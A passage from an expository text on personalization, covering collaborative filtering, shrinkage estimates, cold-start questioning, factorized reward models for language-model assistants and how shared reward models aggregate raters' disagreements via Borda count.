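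Another way is to fix the film factors and solve for the user factors, then fix the user factors and solve for the film factors, and repeat. When the film factors are fixed, finding one user's factors is a simple regression, so a system can add a new user without refitting anything else.

Describing the Netflix films with 50 factors each takes about 890,000 numbers, which the system learns from 100 million ratings. Describing Joe's taste takes another 50. Those 50 numbers have no meaning without the film factors, since reversing the sign of the romance factor for every film and every user would leave all the forecasts unchanged.

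Even a user's own factors, $p_u$, can be built partly from numbers learned from everyone's data. In one version that Koren and colleagues describe, each film the user has shown an interest in contributes its own list of these numbers to the user's factors.

### People with unusual tastes

Collaborative filtering works poorly for people whose tastes resemble nobody else's, whom researchers call grey sheep. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, give two reasons. Even the users most similar to them are not very similar. They are also a minority, so when a system minimizes its total error, the majority's ratings largely determine what the factors describe. If three people in a thousand care whether a film is silent, using a factor for it barely reduces the total error.

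Kowald and Lacic (2022), in *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, measured the effect. They took 3,000 users from each of four services and divided them into three equal groups by how strongly they favoured popular items. These are the average errors of a neighbour method:

| Data (rating scale) | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
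| MovieLens, films (1–5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| BookCrossing, books (1–10) | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| MyAnimeList, anime (1–10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Last.fm, music (1–1,000) | 49.5 | 42.9 | 45.8 |

The least mainstream group's error was 5% to 16% larger than the most mainstream group's. Kowald and Lacic also tried three other methods, and the least mainstream group had the largest error with every method on every service. A form of matrix factorization reduced the gap on MovieLens from 12% to 7%.

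These people tended to have rated more items than anyone else, so a lack of data about them can't be the reason. But a lack of data about the films may be part of it. An obscure film has few ratings, so a system has little information about it regardless of who the user is, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unusual people from the effect of obscure films.

The errors lean towards average taste. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) found that a neighbour method's MovieLens recommendations were more popular than the films people had already rated, by 64% for the least mainstream group and 20% for the most mainstream. Music didn't follow this pattern. Kowald thinks this is because the measure ignores repeated plays of the same song.

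One remedy is to reorder the finished list so that less popular items move up. Li and colleagues instead changed how the system describes each user. Their system calculates a user's factors from the text of all their reviews, and it incurs a penalty if it can't reconstruct the text from those factors. Without the penalty, it could discard what makes a reviewer unusual, because doing so hardly affects the total error. On reviews of videos, music and beer, their method made significantly better predictions for non-mainstream users and largely preserved accuracy for the rest. The method needs plenty of text from each person, which an assistant is more likely to have than a shop.

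### The same design in assistants

In early 2025 three teams applied matrix factorization to language models at about the same time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, explain the main obstacle. An assistant's "item" is a request together with an answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of only ten pieces, so no system could learn separate factors for each one. The solution is to train a neural network, φ, that calculates the factors from the text:

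$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the request and *y* the answer. The network's output takes the place of the film factors $q_i$, and the user's weights $w_u$ take the place of $p_u$. People usually compare two answers instead of giving stars, so the model converts the difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(u \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2))}}$$

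Suppose the two features are brevity and formality. Answer A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.8. A user with weights of 2 and −1 gives A a score of 1.6 and B a score of −0.2, so the model predicts an 86% chance that this user will choose A. For a user with weights of −1 and 2, the chance is 14%. How generously a user rates doesn't affect these predictions, just as it doesn't affect how a system ranks films for one person.

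Developers train the network on many people's comparisons and then freeze it. For a new user, they fit only that user's weights, just as a film service can add a user without refitting its film features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that this requires adding only an anonymous label to the usual training data, showing which comparisons came from the same person.

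In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well as this design. They also asked GPT-4 to describe the features their network had learned, and the descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

### An experiment with 500 simulated users

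Barreto and colleagues tested whether features learned from one set of people can describe other people. They used simulated people so that they could control how much those people disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the request. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 different people possible, and always chose the answer with the better total across the 13 properties.

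A group of these simulated people judged about 61,000 pairs of answers from a public data set. The researchers used the judgements to train a small language model to calculate 32 features, without giving it the 13 real properties. They then gave the system ten judgements from each of 500 new simulated people. For each person, the system fitted only that person's weights, then predicted their choices between new pairs of answers.

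It was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers ran several alternatives on the same task:

- A model with personal weights, but with features learned from unlabelled judgements, did no better than a shared reward model with no personalization.
- More complex personal models did badly, probably because ten examples were too few to fit them.
- GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw the ten judgements in their prompts, did no better than guessing.

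The most useful of these results is that the unlabelled features failed. If half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them, length makes no difference on average, so training on unlabelled judgements doesn't teach a network to measure it. Adjusting a user's weights afterwards can't add a feature that the network never learned.

The failure of the two language models is weaker evidence. Both date from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. A language model's general knowledge of people also doesn't help it predict someone who chooses answers by counting adverbs. The factorized model had an advantage too, since the simulated people chose by exactly the kind of weighted sum it assumes.

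### Tests with real preferences

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and showed each 30 pairs of answers. They used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's weights. The other 15 pairs each contained GPT-4o's standard reply and a version adapted to that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The shared features came entirely from simulated people with assigned traits, so features learned from one population can be useful for another.

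In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains when they predicted choices that real people had already made. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also combines shared features with personal weights, but it learns the starting weights. During training, it repeatedly takes a user, adjusts the weights using a few of that user's judgements, and tests them on the user's other judgements. It then changes the starting weights and the features so that the next adjustment will work better. A new user starts from a population model, and each judgement moves the weights away from it.

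The researchers used two data sets. PRISM holds conversations between people around the world and various language models, and 1,287 of its participants had enough conversations to include, about six each. The other has 40 people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. These are the percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
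| Shared reward model | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| The same, with a newer text representation | 65.3 | 69.6 |

With the older text representation, which most of the rival methods also used, Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by half a point on PRISM and one point on Reddit. LoRe did worse than the shared model on PRISM. On film ratings, by contrast, individual models easily beat a popularity list. These results could mean that six conversations are too few to reveal much about a person, or that people disagree less about answers than about films.

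Cai and colleagues also tried to help people with unusual preferences by giving more weight in training to users whose preferences the model predicted badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users by less than one point, to 38%, which is still worse than tossing a coin. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because each person had only a few test conversations and some would score badly by chance.

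*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier factorized models for estimating each user's weights in isolation and without measuring uncertainty. Without that measure, a weight based on three judgements counts as much as one based on three hundred.

These models also need few features. Cai and colleagues gained almost nothing from using more than two, and Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from more than six. Preferences between answers may be simpler than preferences between films, but sparse data would produce the same result, because a system can't detect subtle differences between people from only a few choices.

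### How varied the users must be

Shared features can describe only the differences that appear among the people who supplied the training data. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to work out exactly how varied those people must be. Kang's condition is that their weights together span every direction in which an error in the features could change someone's best answer. If there are six such directions, the training data must include at least six people, none of whose weights are a mixture of the others', so adding more people with the same tastes as those already included does not help.

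Suppose answers have two features, humour and warmth, and everyone in the training data values them equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two scores. A network that scores an answer 3 for humour and 1 for warmth fits the data as well as one that scores it 1 and 3, and more data from the same people cannot show which is right. For a new user who wants warmth but hates jokes, the first network would predict that they dislike the answer and the second that they like it. Training data from someone with different priorities could have shown which scores were right.

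Kang measures success by regret, the total amount by which an assistant's choices fall short of each user's best option. When the user diversity condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate keeps regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Kang therefore describes user diversity as both necessary and sufficient for keeping regret limited.

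The "necessary" part looks less well supported than this suggests. The theorem covers a fixed set of users and assumes a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next best. Under those assumptions, two networks that gave all the users nearly the same scores would also choose the same best answers, so the condition seems to hold automatically. Kang states the result for previously collected data without requiring diversity. The simulations included only varied users, so they don't show what happens without variety. The argument is more convincing for new users like the one who hates jokes, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

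Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about new users by proving a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, this limit never falls to zero, however many judgements each rater makes. For a fixed total number of judgements, the limit is lowest when each judgement comes from a different person. In practice, though, each rater must make several judgements, because a single choice reveals very little about that person's weights.

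### When people don't judge the same things

Film services can easily compare users because many of them rate the same popular films and the service holds all the ratings. Comparing an assistant's users is harder because conversations are private and two people rarely make exactly the same request.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this problem with PRISM, whose participants each wrote their own prompts. Their method needs several people's opinions of the same answers, so they had language models role-play users and add judgements until each prompt had 50. This supplies the overlap but may reduce the variety of opinions. Zollo and colleagues had a reward model judge answers as 1,000 invented people would. A majority chose the same answer on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half when the researchers simulated users by mixing several reward models. Both groups were simulated, but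 role-playing may well produce the kind of uniformity Kang warns about.

The alternative is to find the overlap between people in the text they judged, as Cai and colleagues did with PRISM. If one person chose the shorter of two poems and another chose the shorter of two recipes, they have judged nothing in common, but a network that represents length can represent their choices as similar. It can also score an answer that nobody has seen before.

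But text features can capture only what the network represents, whereas film factors come from people's behaviour and so can capture qualities that nobody knows how to describe. Developers often take the network from a shared reward model, and the simulated experiment showed that such a network may lack the features on which people disagree. A person's taste is also harder to separate from the task. If one user asks only for code and another only for poems, the first may seem to prefer plain writing, even though almost anyone would want it in code. This confusion doesn't arise when both users judge the same answers.

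Developers could avoid pooling private conversations by paying a panel of people to judge the same answers. Barreto and colleagues note that a central system could learn the shared features while each user's weights are learned "locally" with far less computing power, so a user's own judgements might never have to leave their device. But the panel would have to be as varied as the users, and its judgements would cover only tastes that people share to some degree, such as a liking for brief answers or quiet hotels. The assistant would still have to learn personal facts from the user, such as that a traveller to Lisbon has a cousin there.

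## How much data about one person an individual model needs

An individual model can learn a fact, such as that a traveller has a cousin in Lisbon, from a single mention. Most preferences are harder to infer. Someone who gives three films five stars each may be a generous rater or may have happened to watch three very good films, so a system needs a way to weight such limited evidence.

### Shrinkage

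Koren's baseline predictor handles this problem, for a user's generosity, with one line of arithmetic. It adds up the amounts by which the user's ratings exceeded expectation, given the overall average and each film's usual score. It then divides by the number of ratings, *n*, plus 10:

$$b_u = \frac{\sum (r_{ui} - \mu - b_i)}{n + 10}$$

Suppose Nora rates every film exactly one star above expectation. After five ratings her plain average is 1.0, but the formula gives 5/15 = 0.33. After 50 ratings it gives 50/60 = 0.83. The 10 works like ten extra ratings that match expectation, and it matters less as her own ratings accumulate.

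A short derivation shows why this helps. Suppose people's true generosity varies around zero with variance τ², and each rating equals the true value plus noise with variance σ². The average of *n* ratings then has noise of σ²/*n*. If a system multiplies that average by a weight *w*, its expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between people, and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

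$$w = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

So *k* is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. After *k* observations, a person's own record and the population average should get equal weight. With the best weight, the error is τ²(1 − *w*), so *w* is also the share of the variance between people that the system has captured.

| Ratings from one person | Weight when *k* = 10 |
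|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 209 (the Netflix average) | 0.95 |

The first ten ratings capture 50% of the differences, the next ten add 17 percentage points, and the ten after that add 8. Koren chose the constant by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted ratings he had set aside, rather than calculating it from the two variances. He used a constant of 25 for the films' own scores.

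On this account, the choice between a population model and an individual model is a matter of degree. With no ratings from a person, the formula is a pure population model. It gradually becomes an individual model as the person adds ratings, so there is no threshold at which a system should switch.

How quickly a person's own data becomes a better guide than the population average depends on *k*, which varies by question. People differ a great deal in whether they eat meat, but each person's choice hardly changes from one meal to the next, so *k* is close to zero and one or two observations are enough. A dislike of changing trains may depend more on the day's luggage and weather than on the traveller, in which case *k* is large and the population average remains the better guide for a long time.

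An individual model also needs some new data for each new kind of question, though earlier data about the person still helps. Koren's model is a small example because it gives every user a separate generosity value for each day. The average user rated films on 40 days, which leaves about five ratings per day. On a new day the daily value is zero, so the model uses the user's own long-run generosity instead of the population average.

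How well one kind of choice predicts another depends on how closely the two tastes are related. Suppose that what people will pay for a better hotel has a correlation of 0.5 with what they will pay for a better flight. Perfect knowledge of someone's hotel choices would then explain 0.5², or 25%, of the differences between people over flights. With a *k* of 10, three or four flight bookings would explain as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of one kind of choice can be only as informative as a few observations of another.

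### When similar people become a better guide than everyone

Collaborative filtering has a harder estimation problem, because it must estimate how similar a person is to many others at once. In the small ratings table, Ana's correlation with Ben was 0.95, but it was based on only four films. With so few ratings, about one in 40 people with unrelated tastes would match her that well by chance, or about six in a group of 250.

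*Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) measured how much experience people need before their similarity to others helps predict their tastes. The data came from Jester, a website where visitors rated jokes from −10 to +10. Of its 73,421 raters, 14,116 had rated all 100 jokes, and the researchers used 14,000 of these. Because these ratings were complete, the researchers could pretend that a person had heard only five jokes, or 75, and check predictions against that person's actual ratings of the rest.

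They divided the 14,000 at random into communities of 250, roughly the number of people anyone can know well. In each community they set aside 25 jokes for testing and let people learn from between 5 and 75 of the rest. For every pair of test jokes, each strategy had to predict which one a person had found funnier. The researchers repeated this 2,000 times with new communities and new sets of jokes. These were the main strategies, from the most selective to the least:

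- copy the single most similar person
- average the ten most similar people
- average everyone, weighted by similarity
- average everyone whose taste is at least slightly similar
- average the whole community

Copying a person chosen at random was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so these people shared only a little of their sense of humour. Even so, the best strategies for people who had heard few jokes were the two broadest averages, one of the whole community and one of slightly similar people. Weighting people by similarity and averaging the ten most similar people each needed about 15 jokes to beat the whole-community average. To beat the average of slightly similar people, weighting needed about 20 jokes and averaging the ten most similar needed about 35.

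The two broad averages worked best for more than four-fifths of the people at the lowest level of experience, but for only a tenth at the highest. Copying the most similar person was almost never the best strategy. Larger groups were safer at every level of experience, and the best number of similar people to average was about 100 with little experience and about 30 with the most.

The reason is that correlations based on few ratings are imprecise. When two people's tastes are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings is typically off by about 0.5 if it is calculated from five jokes, 0.27 from 15 and 0.12 from 75. People's similarity to one another, measured over all the jokes, had a standard deviation of only 0.13, so a ranking of the most similar people after five jokes mostly reflects chance.

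The number of jokes needed before similarity-based strategies beat the whole-community average varied widely between people. It depended on a person's average correlation with everyone else and on how much those correlations varied. Someone with mainstream tastes who resembles everyone to about the same degree gains nothing by relying on the most similar people, and for such people similarity-based strategies never overtook the average, even after 75 jokes. The average predicted more than 70% of pairs correctly for the most mainstream people.

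For people whose tastes ran against the majority, averaging the whole community's opinions did worse than guessing. Their best strategy was to average the opinions of the ten people most similar to them, even when they had heard few jokes. An individual model therefore becomes worthwhile soonest for the people a population model serves worst. But a new user's tastes are unknown at first, and since most people's tastes agree at least slightly with the majority's, it is usually better to assume a newcomer's tastes are mainstream.

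The figure of 15 jokes may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one kind of item and from the fifth of visitors who were keen enough to rate every joke. Analytis and colleagues found the same pattern in communities of 25 and among all 14,000 people, but they suspect that using similarity would take longer to help in ordinary life. People's friends tend to resemble them, which leaves smaller differences to detect.

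The strategies also used every correlation unadjusted, however few ratings it was based on. A system that shrank its correlations towards the average would behave like the whole-community average after five jokes and give more weight to similar people as it collected more ratings, so it would not need to switch strategies at 15 jokes.

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede et al., 2018) examines whether other people's opinions can help someone predict their own enjoyment. In its model, the benefit depends on how sharply the person's taste separates one option from another, how diverse the crowd is and how closely the crowd's preferences match the person's. Two laboratory studies, with pieces of music and short films, supported the model. Some population data can therefore improve even people's predictions of their own enjoyment.

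### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

Noise slows learning because it makes *k* larger. It also limits how accurate a forecast can be once the learning is over. The average squared error of a forecast of Nora's next rating is

$$\sigma^2 + \tau^2\frac{k}{n+k}$$

More ratings from Nora push the second term towards zero but don't change the first, because her next rating will also be noisy. Some of σ² comes from tastes that a richer model could predict, such as a love of westerns. The rest comes from inconsistency in her ratings, which limits how accurate predictions can be. Researchers call this limit the magic barrier.

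Asking people to rate the same films again shows how high the barrier is. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) found that people's ratings differed between occasions by an RMSE of 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison.

Both ratings contain noise, so the gap between them overstates the noise in either. If the noise is independent and equally large each time, dividing the gap by √2 gives 0.39 to 0.58 stars for a single rating, and no forecast could have a smaller error. The winning Netflix entry had an error of 0.8554 stars. Under the same assumptions, inconsistency would account for between a fifth and just under half of that entry's squared error.

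That leaves more room for improvement than the statisticians who reviewed the contest believed. But the comparison is loose, because Amatriain and colleagues studied different people from those in the Netflix data. People who rate a film twice may also remember and repeat their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

Because people rate inconsistently, a system can learn from repeating an old question as well as from asking a new one. In a companion study, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate some films again and used the second ratings to reduce noise in the data, which made recommendations much more accurate.

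The same limit applies when an assistant's developers test how well a model predicts which of two answers a person will choose. Suppose people who see the same pair twice make the same choice 80% of the time. If each choice reflects a true preference except for occasional random slips, a perfect model would be right about 89% of the time. Personalized reward models reached about 65% accuracy on the PRISM conversations, but without a repeat test, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 35% was predictable.

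### What to ask a newcomer

A system has no data about a new user, so it must either rely on the population model or collect some data quickly. The classic remedy for this cold-start problem is to ask newcomers to rate a few items when they sign up. People abandon a sign-up that takes too long, so the system has to choose its questions well.

A useful question is one that the person can probably answer and whose answer the system can't guess in advance. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is

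$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of people who say yes. Multiplying this by the chance that the person has seen the film gives a simple score. The three films below are invented:

| Film | Have seen it | Of those, like it | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 90% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Obscure art film | 2% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Well-known, divisive comedy | 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.58 |

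The comedy is the best of the three films to ask a person about. The blockbuster is the easiest to give an opinion on, but nearly everyone gives the same one, so the answer reveals little about that person's taste. Hardly anyone has an opinion of the art film, although those who do are evenly split.

A weakness of the score is that people may disagree about a film for reasons unrelated to their other tastes. With more careful methods, the system asks about the films whose ratings best predict other ratings, and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Someone who loved *Notting Hill* would get a different second question from someone who hated it.

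*Towards more Conversational and Collaborative* points out that the accuracy of collaborative filtering depends on how dense the ratings are as well as the algorithm. It proposes a more conversational system that works with the user to improve its predictions.

A streaming service faces the cold start problem only once per member, but an assistant faces a milder version whenever a user brings a new kind of task, even after years of use, because data from the user's earlier tasks only partly applies to the new one.

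### Experiments that vary an assistant's history

Some assistants learn about a person by adjusting the model itself. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, did this to predict how individual Americans would answer survey questions. They trained a shared model on everybody's answers, then added a small set of parameters for each person and trained those on that person's own answers, typically 20 to 40 of them. To see how much data the personal parameters needed, they repeated the training with only part of each person's answers. These are the percentages of further answers that the model predicted correctly in two surveys:

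| Training data for the personal parameters | Gender and leadership | Trust in science |
|---|---|---|
| No personal parameters (shared model) | 65.2 | 72.1 |
| 10% of the person's answers | 63.3 | 69.1 |
| 20% | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 67.6 | 72.4 |
| 100% | 68.4 | 79.4 |

With 10% of the data, or two to four answers, the personalized model did worse than the shared one. With 20%, the two were about level. Each test covered only several hundred answers, so gaps of a point or two could be chance, but the same dip appeared in both surveys.

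Under the shrinkage formula, a model that gave its personal data the best possible weight would never, on average, do worse than the population model, since it could always set that weight near zero. A dip below the population model therefore means that training gave too much weight to a few answers. Longer training made this worse in another of the researchers' tests, where accuracy on trust in science fell from 78.6% after five passes through the data to 76.9% after ten.

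The shared model's prompt in this comparison included a short written profile of each person, so it wasn't a pure population model. The profile gave demographic facts and drew on ten of the person's survey answers. When the researchers removed the profile in a further test, with Llama 2 as the underlying model, the shared model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 45.8% on gender and leadership and from 70.5% to 64.5% on trust in science. Accuracy changed by no more than three points on three other surveys.

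With the profile in place, the best version of the personal parameters added four points on gender and leadership and nine on trust in science. The short profile helped far more than the personal parameters on one survey and somewhat less on the other. A few facts about a person seem to help much more when they are relevant to the question.

The more common method leaves the model alone and puts records of the user's past behaviour into the prompt. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, tested how many records to include. They used six tasks, such as writing a headline in a journalist's style or predicting how many stars a shopper would give a product. A search program picked the records that looked most relevant to each request. The quality index below combines all six tasks:

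| Past records in the prompt | Quality index | Results worse than with no history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | – |
| 1 | 97.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 19% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 23% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 32% |

One record produced more than half of the gain from five records, and three produced about 90% of it. Ten records did worse than three. The last column shows that even at the best length, the history made nearly a quarter of the results worse. The average rose only because improvements in other results outweighed those losses.

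Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small program, called ENOUGH, to determine how much history each request needs. It adds one record at a time and can stop at any point, even before adding the first. During training, the researchers scored different sets of records by how much more likely they made the correct answer. They raised the score when a person's own record helped more than a similar record from somebody else, and lowered it for longer sets.

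ENOUGH beat eight other methods on all six tasks. It used an average of 510 tokens (word pieces) of history per request, compared with about 918 for five records. It selected no history for 27% of requests from people with short histories and 8% of requests from people with long ones. A short history is less likely to contain anything relevant, so the population model is more often the best available.

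The researchers also added more records after the program had stopped adding them. One extra record improved the result enough to justify adding it in 18% of cases and made the result worse in 17%. With three extra records, those figures were 10% and 36%. The program's decisions were far from perfect, but when it stopped, adding more history usually did not help.

In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve when they varied the number of history items for a question-answering assistant. Answer quality rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off, with small dips. They suggest that later items may be irrelevant or may reflect preferences that conflict with the current request.

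Their own method adds general knowledge about how people differ. From about 66,000 examples in other data sets, they distilled 13 considerations that make an answer suit a person, such as how much complexity the person can handle and what practical limits they face. The assistant picks the considerations that matter for a request and uses them to interpret the person's history. This helped most, compared with using the history alone, when the history had few items.

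Much of that help came from knowledge that was the same for every user. A language model acting as judge scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers at 0.49 without any history and 0.65 with ten history items. Adding the full list of 13 considerations, identical for everyone, raised the score to 0.74, and choosing among them for each request raised it only to 0.76. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the list raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.43. The judge may have given higher scores to answers that covered more considerations, whether or not they suited the user better.

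### Comparing the curves

In *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings*, Kanojiya, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) added personal data to Apple TV's search, which updates its results after every letter a user types. The system represents each title with two lists of numbers, one derived from its written description and the other from which titles people watch one after another. It averages each list across the titles a user has recently watched and moves similar titles up the results. The list derived from the description works for titles nobody has watched yet.

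The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the titles people chose were nearer the top. Personalization raised the score by 2.13% for users who had watched one to five titles and by 4.37% for those who had watched 51 to 100. About half of the largest gain was therefore available within the first five titles, and the rest took dozens more.

These groups contain different people, so the figures don't show how the system learns about any one person. The unpersonalized search also worked worst for the heaviest viewers, scoring 0.680 against 0.733 for the lightest. The heaviest viewers may have gained more partly because their tastes are less common, as with the joke raters who disagreed with the majority. Personalization raised their score only to about 0.71, still below the lightest viewers' unpersonalized score.

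| Experiment | Data on each person | What happened as it grew |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 5 to 75 ratings | Similar people became a better guide than everyone after about 15 |
| Video search | 1 to 100 titles | Half of the largest gain came with the first five |
| Surveys, personal parameters | 2 to 40 answers | Worse than the shared model at first, level at 20% of the data, then better |
| Writing and labelling, records in the prompt | 0 to 10 records | More than half of the gain came with one record, and quality peaked at five |

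The assistants that read records from a prompt improved fastest, probably for several reasons. One past record can contain an article and the journalist's headline for it, which reveals length, tone and vocabulary at once, whereas a joke rating is a single number. The language model has also learned in training what such details usually mean, while new personal parameters must be trained from scratch on a few answers. Part of the first record's benefit may have nothing to do with the person, because any example shows the model what the task looks like. Experiments that swap one user's history for another's can measure that part.

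The recommender curves show no fall like the one after five records. In the shrinkage formula, another observation may help very little, but it never hurts. Extra records can hurt a language model's performance because it reads all the records together and may follow one that doesn't apply. The extra records were also less relevant because the search program had put the best ones first.

An assistant would need more than five facts about a person. Liu and colleagues chose their five from histories that averaged between 16 and 205 records, depending on the task, and every record concerned the same kind of task as the request. A journalist writes hundreds of headlines, but few people book more than a handful of hotels a year. An assistant that handled 20 kinds of errand and needed five relevant records for each would need at least 100 in total. For most errands, it would spend years at the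 low end of these curves, where it would rely mostly on the population model.

How much a personal history helps also depends on how specific the request is. In the Apple TV data, personalization raised the score by 8.63% when users had typed one to three letters, but by only 1.46% when they had typed more. Search without personal data scored 0.77 on the longer queries, while personalized search scored 0.60 on the short ones. That gap is more than three times the gain from personalization on short queries, though the two groups aren't strictly comparable, since people who type more may be looking for titles that are easier to find.

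## The language model's default answer as a population model

Personal history can add less to search results when the query is more detailed, and people usually give an assistant far more detail than they type into a search box. An assistant with no data about its principal can therefore still give a useful answer. This default answer is a population model, and an individual model is worth building only if it improves on that default.

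### What a shared reward model learns from a disagreement

A shared reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers. If $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, training adjusts the scores *r* to make this total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

The loss is small when chosen answers score well above rejected ones. It has no term for who made the choice, whereas the factorized models have separate weights for each user.

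Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to the same request, and 60 choose A. If *d* is the amount by which A outscores B, the loss is

$$60\ln(1+e^{-d}) + 40\ln(1+e^{d})$$

This is lowest when 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)) = 0.6, which gives *d* = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With that gap, the reward model correctly predicts that a randomly chosen rater will pick A 60% of the time. In the next stage of training, an assistant that simply maximizes the score gives A to everyone, including the 40% who would rather have B.

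In practice, developers soften this by penalizing the assistant for moving away from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of such training:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's distribution of answers, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained assistant gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. When β is 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split, as in the averaged distribution that Guan and colleagues describe. But it chooses between A and B at random, so someone who wants B still gets A 60% of the time. Many developers also replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before training, so a 60–40 split and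 a unanimous vote produce the same training data.

The same gap of 0.41 can have quite different causes. Sixty of 100 people may firmly prefer A while the other 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 may hardly care and each pick A six times out of ten. An individual model would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

### Ranking by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when such training involves more than two answers and "hidden context", the reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

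Suppose developers ask conference travellers to compare three hotels in Lisbon. Sixty per cent want to be close to the conference, so they rank the venue hotel first, the old town hotel second and the seaside hotel last. The other 40% want to see some of the city, so they rank the old town hotel first, the seaside hotel second and the venue hotel last.

| Hotel | Share preferring it to the venue | …to the old town | …to the seaside | Borda count | Fitted score |
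|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Old town | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Seaside | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The last column gives the scores that minimize the loss, with the venue hotel set at zero. The old town scores highest, even though 60% of travellers would rather stay at the venue. A popularity list based on first choices would put the venue first.

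The old town leads only because the comparison includes the seaside hotel, which everyone likes less than the old town. Without it, the venue would win by 60% to 40%. Near-copies also change the outcome. If the list included four almost identical hotels at the venue, they would beat the old town by 0.54 to 0.52. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, because developers usually generate the answers that raters compare, and many of those answers differ only slightly in wording. Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. In the original example, the majority could get the venue hotel by pretending to like the old town least.

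Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic criticism that this rewards blandness, which may be one reason assistants' answers are so alike.

It also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose each of the 20% who need the information gains 10 points from it, and each of the others loses one point because it annoys them. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 1.2 points per person, but 80% vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always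 recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit when the differences between raters amount to random noise that is similar for every answer.

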